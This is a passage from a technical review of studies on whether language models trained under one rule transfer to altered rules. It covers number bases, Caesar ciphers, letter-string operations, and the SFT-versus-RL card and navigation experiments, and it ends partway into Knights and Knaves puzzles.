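Copies of the model trained on a single rule got worse at the other rules. When copies were trained on eight rules, accuracy on the held-out ninth rose by 31 points for negation and only 0.4 points for remainders, and fell by 25.5 points for the digit swap. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the model memorised superficial patterns instead of learning to infer rules in general.

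I think this is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks, because the model often failed to learn even the rules it was trained on, and we can't learn much about transfer from those cases. After training on all nine rules, accuracy on new problems rose by 55 points for negation but fell by 21 for digit swaps and 14 for rotations. Even a copy of the model trained only on digit swaps got worse at them.

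Scores on digit swaps may also fall because a model trained on many altered rules learns to change every answer. Swapping 2 and 8 changes nothing in a problem that contains neither digit, so the ordinary answer is often correct, and the model would lose points it used to get by giving that answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for digit rotation, where Qwen2.5-72B did worse when the prompt stated the rule.

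The experiment provides even less evidence about transfer between number bases. Switching from adding a constant to swapping digits is a much larger change than going from base 9 to base 8. The program also picks the new base at random, and the published scores are for the number-base rule as a whole, so they can't separate practice at one base from transfer to another.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of the model with extra training in ordinary mathematics, scored 20% with 64 examples of an unstated rule, while the general version scored 35%. The extra training apparently made the model less able to pick up a changed rule.

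### Networks that learn one base at a time

Other studies train models on addition in an unusual base and test them in that same base. Their results can still show whether a model learns something that could transfer.

*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small pretrained model with 124 million parameters, on base-9 sums of numbers from 0 to 99. When the researchers trained it on a random 70% of the sums, it answered all the others correctly. They then trained it on every sum except a square block of 441 neighbouring ones, centred on 50+50. Although this gave the model more training data, it failed on sums in the middle of the block while still solving those near the edges. It was evidently relying on similar sums from training, and a random split always leaves some of those in the training set.

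A perfect score on unseen base-9 sums doesn't show that a model has learned to carry in base 9. A model that fails on kinds of sums missing from its training data in one base seems unlikely to handle a new base.

Training GPT-2 on written steps changed where it failed. In decimal addition, it then failed mainly on problems that needed a column step absent from training, such as 4+4+1. It had learned a table of single-column results. Such a table would be of limited use in another base because, of the 64 pairs of digits from 0 to 7, 28 have sums that are written differently in base 8 and base 9.

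The same researchers had more success when they put a program for column addition in the prompt and trained the model to quote each line when applying it. After training on 100 examples with up to five digits, GPT-3.5 scored over 95% on 12-digit decimal sums. The method looks promising for transfer between bases, since a tester could change only the base in the program. The researchers tested it on longer decimal sums and on joining the last letters of words, but not on another base.

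A single network can learn to write numbers in many bases when the base is part of its input. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on bases 2 to 30 together. Given a number up to 999, a base and a position, the network had to produce the digit at that position. Accuracy was 99.83% on combinations of number and base that were missing from the training data. But every base appeared in training with other numbers, so the network might have learned 29 separate rules instead of one that works for any base. Leaving a base such as 17 out of training altogether would have tested this.

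Some rules are also much easier to learn than others. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) showed this in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* by changing what each column carries to the next. In base 3, for example, addition can carry 2 instead of 1 and still be consistent, which amounts to counting 0, 2, 1. Base 5 has 125 carry rules that work for two-digit numbers. The researchers trained a separate small network on each rule in bases 3 to 5, using three-digit numbers and presenting the digits one column at a time.

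When the rule always carried the same digit, the networks were nearly perfect on six-digit sums and still accurate on ten-digit ones. Training on short sums therefore did produce a procedure that worked on longer ones, at least when the columns were already lined up. The networks did much worse when the carried digit varied in complicated ways. But each network had inputs only for the digits of its own base, so Dawes and colleagues could not have tested a base-3 network in base 5 without rebuilding it.

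The difficulty of a base also depends on the operation. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, networks had to halve even numbers and replace each odd number $n$ with $3n+1$. They learned this far more easily in base 6 than in base 8. Base 6 is easy because 3 divides it, so the carry out of a column depends only on that column's digit. In base 8 the carry can also depend on the incoming carry, so a change in the last digit can affect the first. When the rule was $5n+1$ instead, the bases divisible by 5 were easy.

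In ordinary base-$b$ addition, an incoming carry passes through a column when the column's two digits add to $b-1$. With random digits, this happens in one column in nine in base 9 and one in eight in base 8. The two bases are about equally hard by this measure, which makes them a good pair for a transfer test.

Transfer to a larger base may be harder than transfer to a smaller one, because a larger base adds new digits. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tested models on digits left out of their training, including in base-8 arithmetic. The models generalised best to 3, 4 and 5 and worst to 0, 7 and 1. The new digits in a larger base are always the highest ones, like 7 in base 8. This suggests testing a model trained on base 9 in both base 7 and base 11.

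The best hint that skill in one base helps with another comes from pretraining. *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021) trained a 220-million-parameter T5 model on 15-digit addition in bases 2, 3, 10 and 19, and pretraining helped even in the rare bases. Ordinary text contains far more decimal sums than base-19 ones, so some of this benefit may be transfer from decimal addition. It may also come from general skills such as tracking positions in a long string.

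Pretraining may also favour the correction shortcut. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that language models represent numbers with features that repeat every 2, 5 and 10. A feature with period 10 identifies the last digit, which suits decimal addition. Base-9 addition needs a count that starts again at nine, so a pretrained model may find it easier to work out the decimal sum and adjust it than to build a new way of adding. I infer this from the paper's results, which don't test it.

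### Shift ciphers

"Shift cipher" is another name for the Caesar cipher described earlier, in which the alphabet starts again at A after Z. To decode KRXVH with a shift of 3, we move each letter back three places, so K becomes H, R becomes O, X becomes U, V becomes S and H becomes E. The decoded word is HOUSE.

Transfer should be easier between cipher shifts than between number bases. A model that can only undo a shift of 3 could decode a shift of 4 by moving each letter back one more place. The correction is the same for every letter, and there are no carries to track.

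Early chatbots were much better at some cipher shifts than others. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more accurate on shifts that appear more often online. The researchers estimated how common each shift is by searching web text for phrases such as "Caesar cipher" and sorting the results by shift.

Later models showed the same pattern. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites 2024 work by Prabhakar and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well on shifts of 1, 3 and 13 and worse on others. The *Strategy-Induct* method generates instructions for a task and adds them to the prompt. This helped more on the uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. If so, the models could already follow much of the general procedure but didn't use it reliably.

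Models can also make mistakes after describing the method correctly. In one example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It explained that each letter moves back three places, then answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should be "rakibo", which GPT-4o seems to have replaced with a similar English word. With a shift of 6, it decoded a text correctly when it wrote out every letter, but made mistakes when it encoded a text without writing out every letter.

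Reasoning models had similar trouble. *CipherBank* (2025), which covers a range of ciphers, found that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had only moderate accuracy, but that their wrong answers were often close to the right ones. The models apparently understood the ciphers but made mistakes in applying them, so low accuracy on a rare shift needn't mean that a model lacks the general rule. Both models are well behind current ones, and their scores are a poor guide to what models can do now.

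Unlike these studies, the cipher experiment by Cook and colleagues changed the models' weights, and it found that training on code made accuracy more even across shifts.

### Training from scratch on rotations and shifts

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained language models from scratch on short strings of letters, so no earlier training could help with the rules. Their set-up, DataAlchemy, has two main operations. A rotation (R) moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and a position shift (S) moves the first letter of the string to the end. Applied to APPL, R gives NCCY and S gives PPLA.

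Each problem consists of a string and two labels, which name the operations to apply in order. The model writes the intermediate string and then the answer. For APPL with R followed by S, it should write NCCY and then CCYN.

The models got everything right on the pairs of operations they had trained on. On new pairs of familiar operations, they got 0.01% of the full solutions right. When one or both operations were new, they got none right. The next table shows percentage accuracy separately for the intermediate steps and the final answers.

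| Trained on | Tested on | Steps correct | Answer correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR, RS, SR | SS | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| RS, SR, SS | RR | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| RS | SR | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SR | RS | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In the SS test, the models carried out the first shift correctly and then went wrong, probably because of the training data. The training pairs were RR, RS and SR, so the models had to read the second label after a rotation, but after a shift they could always rotate and be right. They seem to have kept rotating even when the label called for another shift. The RR test has the same flaw, with shifts and rotations swapped. As with a frozen prompt, the models could ignore part of the instructions during training.

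The few correct answers are coincidences. For the string ANAN, a rotation and a position shift both give NANA, so a model can apply the wrong operation and still get the right result. This is true of 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, or about 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%.

The last two rows show the opposite error, a correct answer reached by the wrong steps. Rotation changes the letters and the position shift changes their places, so their order doesn't affect the result. A model trained only on RS can ignore the labels, rotate first every time and still answer SR correctly. Given APPL, it would write NCCY as the intermediate string instead of PPLA, then finish with the correct answer, CCYN. A tester who marked only the answers would report perfect transfer to a held-out variant.

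Zhao and colleagues removed this coincidence by adding an operation that reverses the string, which gives a different result depending on whether it comes before or after the position shift. Models trained on one order now got none of the steps or answers right on the other.

When trained on three of the four pairs of these operations, the models got 7% to 9% of the full solutions right on the fourth pair. This is better than before, but some of it is luck. If a model applied the operation that had always come next in training, it would still be right for one four-letter string in 26, or about 4%.

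Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on a small share of problems with the new pair, and 0.015% was generally enough for accuracy to rise quickly. That would be about 70 examples in a data set the size of all four-letter strings. They describe such fine-tuning as a patch that widens what the model has seen without giving it abstract reasoning.

I'm not sure that is the best interpretation. Memorising 70 strings wouldn't let a model solve hundreds of thousands of others, so it must have either learned the operation from those examples or already known most of it. For a new pair of familiar operations, perhaps it only had to learn to read the second label. Zhao and colleagues could have checked this by giving the same examples to an untrained model. If the trained model learned faster, that would be transfer, even though it wouldn't show up in accuracy before fine-tuning.

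The models also failed when the operations stayed the same but the length or letters of the strings changed. After training on four-letter strings, they produced no fully correct solutions for strings of three or five letters, and often gave four letters anyway. Models trained on the letters A to M failed on N to Z. Their trouble with new rules was therefore part of a broader failure to generalize beyond the training data.

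Zhao and colleagues support their account with an upper bound on the error. If the loss on any problem is at most $B$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $R_{\text{test}}$ is the expected test loss, $\hat R_{\text{train}}$ is the average loss on $n$ training examples, and $\Delta$ measures how far the training and test problems differ. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. A held-out rule that appears in the prompt makes every test problem different from every training problem, so $\Delta$ is 1. The bound then allows a loss of more than $2B$, although the loss can never exceed $B$. It is true but says nothing about whether a model will transfer, so the case rests on the experiments.

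### Do these failures apply to large pretrained models?

Results from small models trained on strings of letters may not apply to models pretrained on much of the internet. Pretraining data contains many procedures, often explained in words, and a pretrained model may have learned how to combine them.

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern at every size. They also fine-tuned two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the same kind of problem, and both reached 100% on the pairs of operations used in training. On a new pair of familiar operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.5% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%, and both scored zero when either operation was new. So neither size nor pretraining was enough to make the learning transfer in this set-up.

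But the set-up makes transfer to a new operation impossible. The labels are arbitrary and the prompt never explains them, so even a person who had learned one label couldn't guess that another meant "move the first letter to the end". The zeros for new operations therefore don't show whether a model can follow a new rule that it can read. The failures on new pairs are more informative, because training had covered both labels, but the models could often ignore one of them.

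The fine-tuning of the pretrained models also ran for 24,000 updates of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples in one fixed format. That much repetition could easily teach a model to ignore everything except the pattern that works. A shorter run with varied prompts might give a different result, especially if the training prompts stated the rule, such as "replace each letter with the one 13 places later", and the test prompts changed the 13 to a 5.

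There is also evidence that small models trained from scratch can transfer when they see enough rules. *ALICE* (2025) trained a model with 85 million parameters to solve substitution ciphers, in which any letter can stand for any other, so there is no shift to find. The researchers varied only the number of different ciphers, keeping the number of training examples the same. The model did badly on new ciphers after training on 1,000, but solved them with high accuracy after training on 1,500. The alphabet allows $26!$ such ciphers, about $4\times10^{26}$, so the model can't have memorised them. The models in the main DataAlchemy tests trained on at most three pairs of operations, which may explain their failure better than their size does.

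## Does training on one rule of a card or navigation game carry over to another?

Zhao and colleagues' letter-string models could not have followed a new operation, because the prompt never explained what its label meant. It is fairer to state the new rule in plain words, as Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) did for a card game and a navigation task in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained copies of one model on a single rule, using either SFT or RL, and tested them on another. RL raised accuracy under the held-out rule and SFT lowered it.

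The paper's title has become a common summary of how the two methods differ. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook updated in November 2026, presents the result as settled ("The answer is clear"). Later experiments make it less certain, because SFT does much better on the same card game with different training data.

### One hand under two card rules

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model gets four cards and has to write a formula that equals 24, using each card's value exactly once. An ace counts as 1. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 under the trained rule, but as 11, 12 and 13 under the held-out rule. The prompt states which rule applies.

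One of the paper's examples is the hand ace, 3, king, 6. With the king worth 10, the model can write 3×10 − 6×1 = 24. With the king worth 13, the same formula gives 33, so the model needs a different formula to make 24, such as (13−1)×6÷3. In the paper, the model writes (1+6)×3+13, which equals 34, and a checking program rejects it. A model that still counted the king as 10 would write 3×10 − 6×1, which equals 24 but uses a 10 that isn't in the hand.

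In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through a city, choosing at each step to turn, go forward or stop. The model names each turn by compass direction under the trained rule, and as "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right" under the held-out rule. A typical direction is "turn left to face east", for which the correct action is "east" under the trained rule and "left" under the held-out one. The model can therefore often find both answers in the same sentence and only has to pick the kind of word that the prompt allows.

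Both tasks also have a picture version, in which the model sees photographs of the street or an image of the cards.

### Training with a checking program

Chu and colleagues used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model with 11 billion parameters that accepts text and images. They first trained it with SFT under the trained rule. Without this step, RL made no progress on the card game, because the model wrote long, disorganised replies that never earned a reward. They then trained one copy of the resulting model with more SFT and another with RL, using the same amount of computation for each.

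The SFT examples paired a prompt with a correct answer and contained no reasoning. The RL training used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO that trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. After each answer, the checking program, called a verifier, reported whether it was right. If it was wrong, the model tried again with its earlier attempts and the verifier's messages in the prompt. The model had up to five attempts at each hand of cards and two at each navigation step.

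A correct card formula earned a reward of 5. A valid formula with the wrong total earned −1, one that used a number not in the hand earned −2, and other invalid answers earned −3. The models had the same number of attempts in testing as in training, and a hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

The table shows accuracy under the held-out rule. Accuracy is the percentage of hands solved in the card game and the percentage of single steps that were correct in the navigation game.

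| Task | Shared starting point | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, pictures | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

### The gain on cards is small

RL raised the held-out score in all four cases and SFT lowered it in all four, so the direction of the effect is probably not due to chance. But on the text version of the card game, RL added only 3.5 points, and the model still failed on 85% of the hands after five attempts at each.

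Even this gain seems to depend on having several attempts. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts allowed, RL improved the held-out score by 0.48 points with one attempt, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten. RL may therefore have taught the model mainly to try something different after a rejection, which is useful under any card rule, rather than to apply a new rule correctly the first time.

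In the picture version, RL also made the model better at recognising the cards, which could account for some of the 3-point gain. When the researchers trained on black suits and tested on red ones under the same rule, RL added 17.6 points. SFT never did well on the picture version, even under the trained rule, and ten more runs with other settings didn't fix this, so its low held-out score there is weak evidence about transfer.

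The prompt may also have lowered scores on the held-out card rule. In the paper's printed examples of that rule, the task description gives the face cards the values 11, 12 and 13, but the instructions for formatting the answer still say that they count as 10. This mistake might be only in the printed examples. If the tests used the same text, the models received contradictory instructions, and the scores are probably too low for both methods.

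### A correct turn in the wrong words

The navigation result is more impressive because gains at each step compound over a route. Per-step accuracy rose from 80.8% to 91.8%, which would raise the completion rate for ten-step routes from 12% to 43% if errors were independent. In the picture version, though, neither method completed more than 1% of routes.

Performance fell from 80.8% to 1.3% after SFT. The paper's example of a failure suggests that the model could still find the correct turn but expressed it in the words it was trained on. The direction was to turn right to face northwest, the prompt allowed only left and right turns, and the model answered "northwest". Lambert instead takes the drop to mean that SFT destroyed spatial reasoning the model already had.

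A model that kept using compass directions could score near zero even if its ability to navigate were intact. The routes in the paper's examples begin with a turn, and a route ends after two failed attempts at a step. The model would probably fail the opening turn and never reach the forward steps, which it might get right because going forward is the same action under both rules.

### Which card rule is the default?

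Chu and colleagues trained with face cards worth 10 and treated 11, 12 and 13 as the new rule. But many people who play the 24 game with a full deck count the face cards as 11, 12 and 13, while others count them as 10 or leave them out. Pretraining text surely includes both numbering conventions, and it isn't obvious which is more common.

If 11, 12 and 13 are the default values, the experiment trained the model on an altered rule and then tested it on the ordinary one. SFT's fall in accuracy from 11.5% to 3.4% would then mean that the model failed to retain the default rule, keeping only 30% of its starting accuracy. RL's gain would mean that training on an altered rule helped slightly with the ordinary game. The navigation test is ambiguous in the same way because people commonly use both compass directions and left and right. The model may well have seen the rules in both tests before.

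The held-out card rule also changes the arithmetic. Every held-out hand contained at least one face card, which this rule counts as a number above 10, and the trained rule has no numbers that high. A model could read the new rule correctly and still fail because it had never practised with numbers like 13. The card scores can't distinguish this failure from misreading the rule.

### When SFT stops matters

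The comparison also depends on how long SFT runs. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (OOD, "out of distribution", here means under the held-out rule), Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) repeated both tasks with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-7B and tested the models throughout training. On the card game, Llama had learned the answer format by checkpoint 50. Its accuracy under the held-out rule kept rising for a while, then fell while its accuracy under the trained rule continued to improve.

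Jin and colleagues then started RL from different SFT checkpoints. RL recovered some of the lost held-out accuracy, but only when it began between about checkpoints 420 and 1200, and it generally didn't beat SFT's earlier best score. They argue that Chu and colleagues saw an advantage for RL because they compared the methods from a single late checkpoint, after SFT had already lost much of its held-out accuracy.

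Giving SFT and RL equal computation may have made this worse. RL uses much of its computation to generate answers, which SFT doesn't do. With equal computation, SFT can train on about three times as many tokens as RL in the card game, according to Chu and colleagues' formula for estimating computation. If held-out accuracy falls as SFT continues, those extra tokens are a disadvantage.

Scores on the trained rule don't show when accuracy on held-out rules peaks, so to use early stopping, a developer would have to test the model on other rules during training. The stopping point may matter less with RL, at least when it starts from a suitable checkpoint.

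Jin and colleagues also suggest that the difference arises because some puzzles have several solutions. For ace, 3, king, 6 with the king worth 10, both 3×10 − 6×1 and (3×10 − 6)÷1 are correct. If the training data contain only the first, SFT makes it more likely and the second less likely, whereas RL rewards both. SFT may therefore teach the model to favor particular formulas when it only needs to learn what makes a formula correct.

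### The frozen-prompt hypothesis

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue that SFT transfers poorly to new rules because the training prompt is fixed. The sentence that gives the face cards their values never changes during training, so the model learns to attend only to the cards.

The experiments used two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and two games, GeneralPoints and Sokoban. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. Its altered rule renames the four moves, so a model trained to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right" might have to answer 1, 2, 3 or 4, with the meanings given in the prompt.

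Lin and colleagues also measured validity, because a low score doesn't show whether a model ignored the rule or followed it badly. A card answer is valid if it gives the face cards their stated values and forms a legal formula, whether or not it equals 24. A Sokoban answer is valid if it uses one of the permitted names for a move, even if the move is bad. Early in SFT, most answers were valid under new rules. As training went on, validity dropped quickly, except for Qwen2.5-7B on cards, where it stayed moderate.

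They then built what they call fake environments, where the prompt states a new rule but the program scores answers by the old one. For example, if the prompt says that face cards count as 5, a correct solution for the hand ace, 3, king, 6 is 3×6 + 5 + 1. The fake environment would reject this and accept 3×10 − 6×1. A model that follows the prompt should score close to zero, and one that ignores it should score about as well as it did under the trained rule.

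On Sokoban, Qwen scored 93% in the fake environment and 98% under the trained rule, while Llama scored 90% and 92%. Both models could still solve the puzzles but were using the old names. This makes the similar explanation for V-IRL more plausible, although Chu and colleagues did not run such a test. On cards, Llama scored 68% in the fake environment and 71% under the trained rule, so it was ignoring the prompt there too.

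The frozen prompt accounts for three of the four cases, but not for Qwen on the card game. Qwen scored only 1% in the fake environment, so it had not simply kept the old card values. But it solved just 23% of hands when face cards were worth 5, compared with 61% under the trained rule. It seems to have read the new rule often enough but then failed to find a formula.

### Varied rules and written reasoning

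If a fixed prompt causes the problem, varying the rule in training should help. For the card game, Lin and colleagues added examples in which all three face cards were worth 8 or 9, or in which the jack, queen and king were worth 7, 8 and 9. For Sokoban, they replaced the move names with four random words in each example and gave their meanings in the prompt.

They also tried training on a chain of thought instead of the bare answer. To produce the chains of thought, they first trained another model, Qwen3-8B, on each task with RL. They then sampled 16 of its responses to each problem and kept the correct ones.

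The table shows the percentage of hands solved. "All 5" means the jack, queen and king are each worth 5. The RL models had ten steps of SFT on the written reasoning before GRPO.

| Model and training | Trained rule (all 10) | All 5 | All 7 | All 12 | 11, 12, 13 | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answers only | 61 | 23 | 25 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen, varied rules | 78 | 71 | 70 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
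| Qwen, reasoning | 95 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 86 | 0 |
| Qwen, varied rules and reasoning | 96 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 89 | 0 |
| Qwen, RL | 93 | 80 | 87 | 82 | 80 | 5 |
| Llama, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 68 |
| Llama, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 72 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama, reasoning | 96 | 91 | 93 | 83 | 86 | 0 |
| Llama, varied rules and reasoning | 97 | 93 | 93 | 90 | 89 | 0 |
| Llama, RL | 92 | 87 | 83 | 72 | 76 | 0 |

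Varying the rule without adding reasoning raised Llama's score from 0% to 64% when the face cards were worth 5, but only to 10% when they were worth 12. The models had evidently learned to read the rule, since they scored zero in the fake environment, but they had not learned how to make 24 from unfamiliar numbers.

The good scores when face cards are worth 5 or 7 may show little more than the model translating the cards and recalling a memorized formula. If a king is worth 5, the hand ace, 3, king, 6 is equivalent to ace, 3, 5, 6, which can appear in training. Four values from 1 to 10 give only 715 combinations, and the training set had 10,000 examples, so a model could memorize formulas for these hands. A king worth 12 gives a combination that never appears in training, so recall doesn't help. Translating the face cards is still a form of transfer, because the model uses a rule it has read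 but not trained on, but it doesn't require a general method for solving the puzzle.

Training on written reasoning made a much bigger difference. Models trained on reasoning under the single rule of 10 solved 83% to 93% of hands under the other four rules, and varying the rules as well added at most 7 points. A model that writes out its reasoning presumably restates the value of each card and then tries combinations until one works, a procedure that is the same whatever the king is worth. Both models also solved 80% of hands with a card worth 14 to 19, but on hands with five cards Qwen solved only 26% and Llama 18%.

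The two reasoning rows without varied rules are the best evidence so far that training on one rule carries over to another. Lin and colleagues don't give scores before training in these results, but they mention that the untuned models rarely earned any reward. If those scores were near zero, the transfer ratios would be between about 0.87 and 0.97. But the untuned models may have failed partly because they didn't know the answer format, so some of the gain may come from learning the format rather than a new ability.

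Sokoban shows the opposite pattern. When the moves were renamed, both models scored zero after training on answers alone. Averaged over three renamings, training with varied names raised the score to 88% for both models, while adding only reasoning raised it to 58% for Qwen and 32% for Llama. With both changes, Qwen scored 98% and Llama 96%. Renaming the moves doesn't change the puzzle, so the model only has to read the new names, which it practices directly when trained on varied prompts. In the card game, new card values also change the arithmetic the model has to do.

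Lin and colleagues also tried penalising the model for moving away from its original weights or outputs during SFT. For Llama on Sokoban, the strongest weight penalty raised scores under renamed moves from zero to between 48% and 67%, but lowered the score under the trained names from 92% to 77%. On cards, neither model scored above 27% under the new rules with any of the penalties. Staying close to the original model seems to protect its ability to follow instructions, but it also makes the task harder to learn.

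### How fair is the comparison with RL?

In the table, SFT with reasoning beats RL under every card rule. Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT on suitable data can match or exceed RL, but several features of the experiment weaken this conclusion.

The researchers saved many checkpoints of each model and reported the one with the best average score across the trained rule and the test variants, excluding only the fake environment. They therefore used the held-out rules both to choose the models and to test them. Held-out accuracy can rise and then fall during SFT, so this method may pick a favourable checkpoint that a developer without the test results would miss. The RL checkpoints were chosen the same way, so the ranking of the two methods is more trustworthy than the scores.

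A bigger problem is that the reasoning came from a newer model that RL had already trained on the same task. RL had found the successful solutions, and SFT trained other models to imitate them. This shows that SFT can pass on a method that works under new rules, but not that SFT could have produced such a method without RL.

It is also unclear whether the RL models were trained on varied rules. Lin and colleagues write that RL used the same task configurations as SFT, which could mean the single rule or the full mixture. If RL used only the single rule, it should be compared with SFT on reasoning alone. SFT still scores higher on cards in that comparison, but by smaller margins of 3 to 10 points for Qwen and 4 to 11 for Llama. If RL did use varied rules, it should be compared with the combined training, and the gap is wider.

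The RL runs also varied in quality. On Sokoban, Llama reached only 43% under the trained names after RL, so its 19% average under renamed moves mostly reflects a failure to learn the puzzle. On five-card hands, Llama scored 37% after RL, well above the 23% it scored after training with varied rules and reasoning. With two tasks and one reported result per method, it's hard to say that either method is better in general.

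RL can produce a larger gain than the small one in the original study. Chu and colleagues' model solved 15% of hands with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, using up to five attempts, while Lin and colleagues' RL models solved 76% and 80% with one attempt each. The models and RL algorithms differed, but the most obvious change is that the later models reasoned in writing before answering, whereas Chu and colleagues asked for the formula almost immediately. Written reasoning seems to have helped with new card rules under both kinds of training.

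### Giving SFT as much data as RL

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, that the usual comparison gives RL far more answers per problem to learn from than SFT.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on mathematics problems and tested on 12 benchmarks in other areas, including science, planning and common sense. Its average score rose from 33.8 out of 100 before training to 43.8 after reinforcement learning (RL), which used eight attempts at each problem. The solutions for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) came from the finished RL model, the larger Qwen3-14B, or a mix of the two.

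| SFT data | From the RL model | From Qwen3-14B | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | 38.7 | 34.9 | 40.1 |
| As many attempts as RL, right and wrong | 43.7 | 36.7 | 44.4 |

The larger data sets had about 138,000 attempts, and roughly 98,600 of them reached the wrong answer. Most of the intermediate steps in these wrong attempts were correct, according to two other models that graded a sample. Replacing about 10,000 wrong attempts with correct ones left the average almost unchanged, at 43.4. Training repeatedly on a smaller set of attempts, with the same amount of computation, gave worse results than training on the full set, so variety mattered more than the amount of training.

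The best mixture scored 0.6 points higher than RL, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4, so it is safer to treat them as tied. Hou and colleagues describe the mixture as generalising better, but they trained only one model of each kind, and another run might come out differently. With a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

The best data mixture took 90% of its attempts from the RL model. The larger Qwen3-14B was a much worse source on its own, even with the full number of attempts. As in the card experiment, SFT caught up with RL by using data from an RL-trained model.

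They explain the effect of quantity by arguing that a larger data set includes more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They support this with a proof about a simplified one-layer network. Suppose each question has $K$ possible methods. After SFT, the network does well on new questions that need a method used in at least $1/\log K$ of the training solutions. If the method's share is below $1/K$, the network answers correctly with probability at most one half. With RL, the network learns all the methods about equally. The proof assumes that pretraining has already linked each clue in a question to its answer, so training only has to teach the network where to look.

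Some of the benchmark gains may come from answer format. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten choices per question, so guessing should score around 10%. The original model scored 9.2% and the RL model 45.7%, but SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem lowered the score to 1.1%. A score that far below guessing probably means the model is giving answers that the scoring program can't read. MMLU-Pro and two other benchmarks account for about four-fifths of RL's average gain.

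More importantly for altered rules, Hou and colleagues tested transfer from mathematics to other subjects, not to a changed rule within the trained task. A model could do well on all 12 benchmarks and still count every king as 10 when the prompt says 13. Their results show that unequal data can make SFT look worse than RL, but they don't show whether more data would improve SFT on the card game under a new rule. Chu and colleagues added examples with mistakes and verifier messages to the SFT data for cards, and held-out accuracy still fell. More examples with the same fixed prompt would provide no extra training signal to use the stated rule.

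### What survives of "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

Under the original conditions, where the training data contain only answers, the prompt never changes and training runs for long enough, a model trained with SFT tends to lose accuracy under other rules. Lin and colleagues and Jin and colleagues each reproduced this with more than one model.

The slogan is wrong as a claim about SFT in general. SFT on written reasoning under one card rule produced high accuracy under four other rules, including two with numbers above 10. With the same loss function, scores were near zero or near 90% depending on the text the model imitated.

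The frozen-prompt hypothesis doesn't explain one advantage of RL. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, the RL copy trained under the same fixed rule as the SFT copy and could also have ignored it without hurting its training performance, yet its held-out accuracy rose. One likely reason is that RL reinforces answers the model already gives, which changes the model less than imitating someone else's answers does. But when Chu and colleagues started RL from a navigation model that SFT had trained for too long, with held-out accuracy below 1%, RL couldn't restore that accuracy.

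The best SFT results also relied on RL for training data. SFT transferred between card rules when the training data contained reasoning from an RL-trained model, and most of the solutions that let SFT match RL across subjects also came from an RL-trained model. These experiments don't show whether SFT would do as well with reasoning written by people, or by a model that had never had RL on the task.

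## Do models trained on puzzles and board games cope when the rules change?

Models trained on one set of rules mostly keep following those rules, even when the prompt states different ones. Training on several sets of rules helps, especially when the new rules resemble the trained ones. Researchers have tested changes ranging from swapping the meanings of two words to hiding the rules so that the model has to discover them by trial and error.

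### Knights who lie

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver works out who is which. Suppose Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave, while Jacob says that they are both of the same kind. If Oliver is a knight, then Jacob is a knave and his claim is false, which is consistent because knaves lie. If Oliver is a knave, Jacob can't be a knight, because his claim would be false, and he can't be a knave, because his claim would be true. So Oliver is the knight and Jacob is the knave.

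Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on such puzzles. They trained a separate copy for each number of people in a puzzle, from two to eight, generally on 1,000 puzzles. They trained some copies on the answers alone and others on worked steps as well. They then tested the models on changed versions of the puzzles.

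| Change | Example | Is the old answer still right? |
|---|---|---|
| New statement | Oliver makes a different claim | No |
| One part of a statement | Oliver now says that Jacob is a knight | No |
| Order | Jacob speaks before Oliver | Yes |
| Personal names | Oliver becomes Zephyr | Yes, with the new name |
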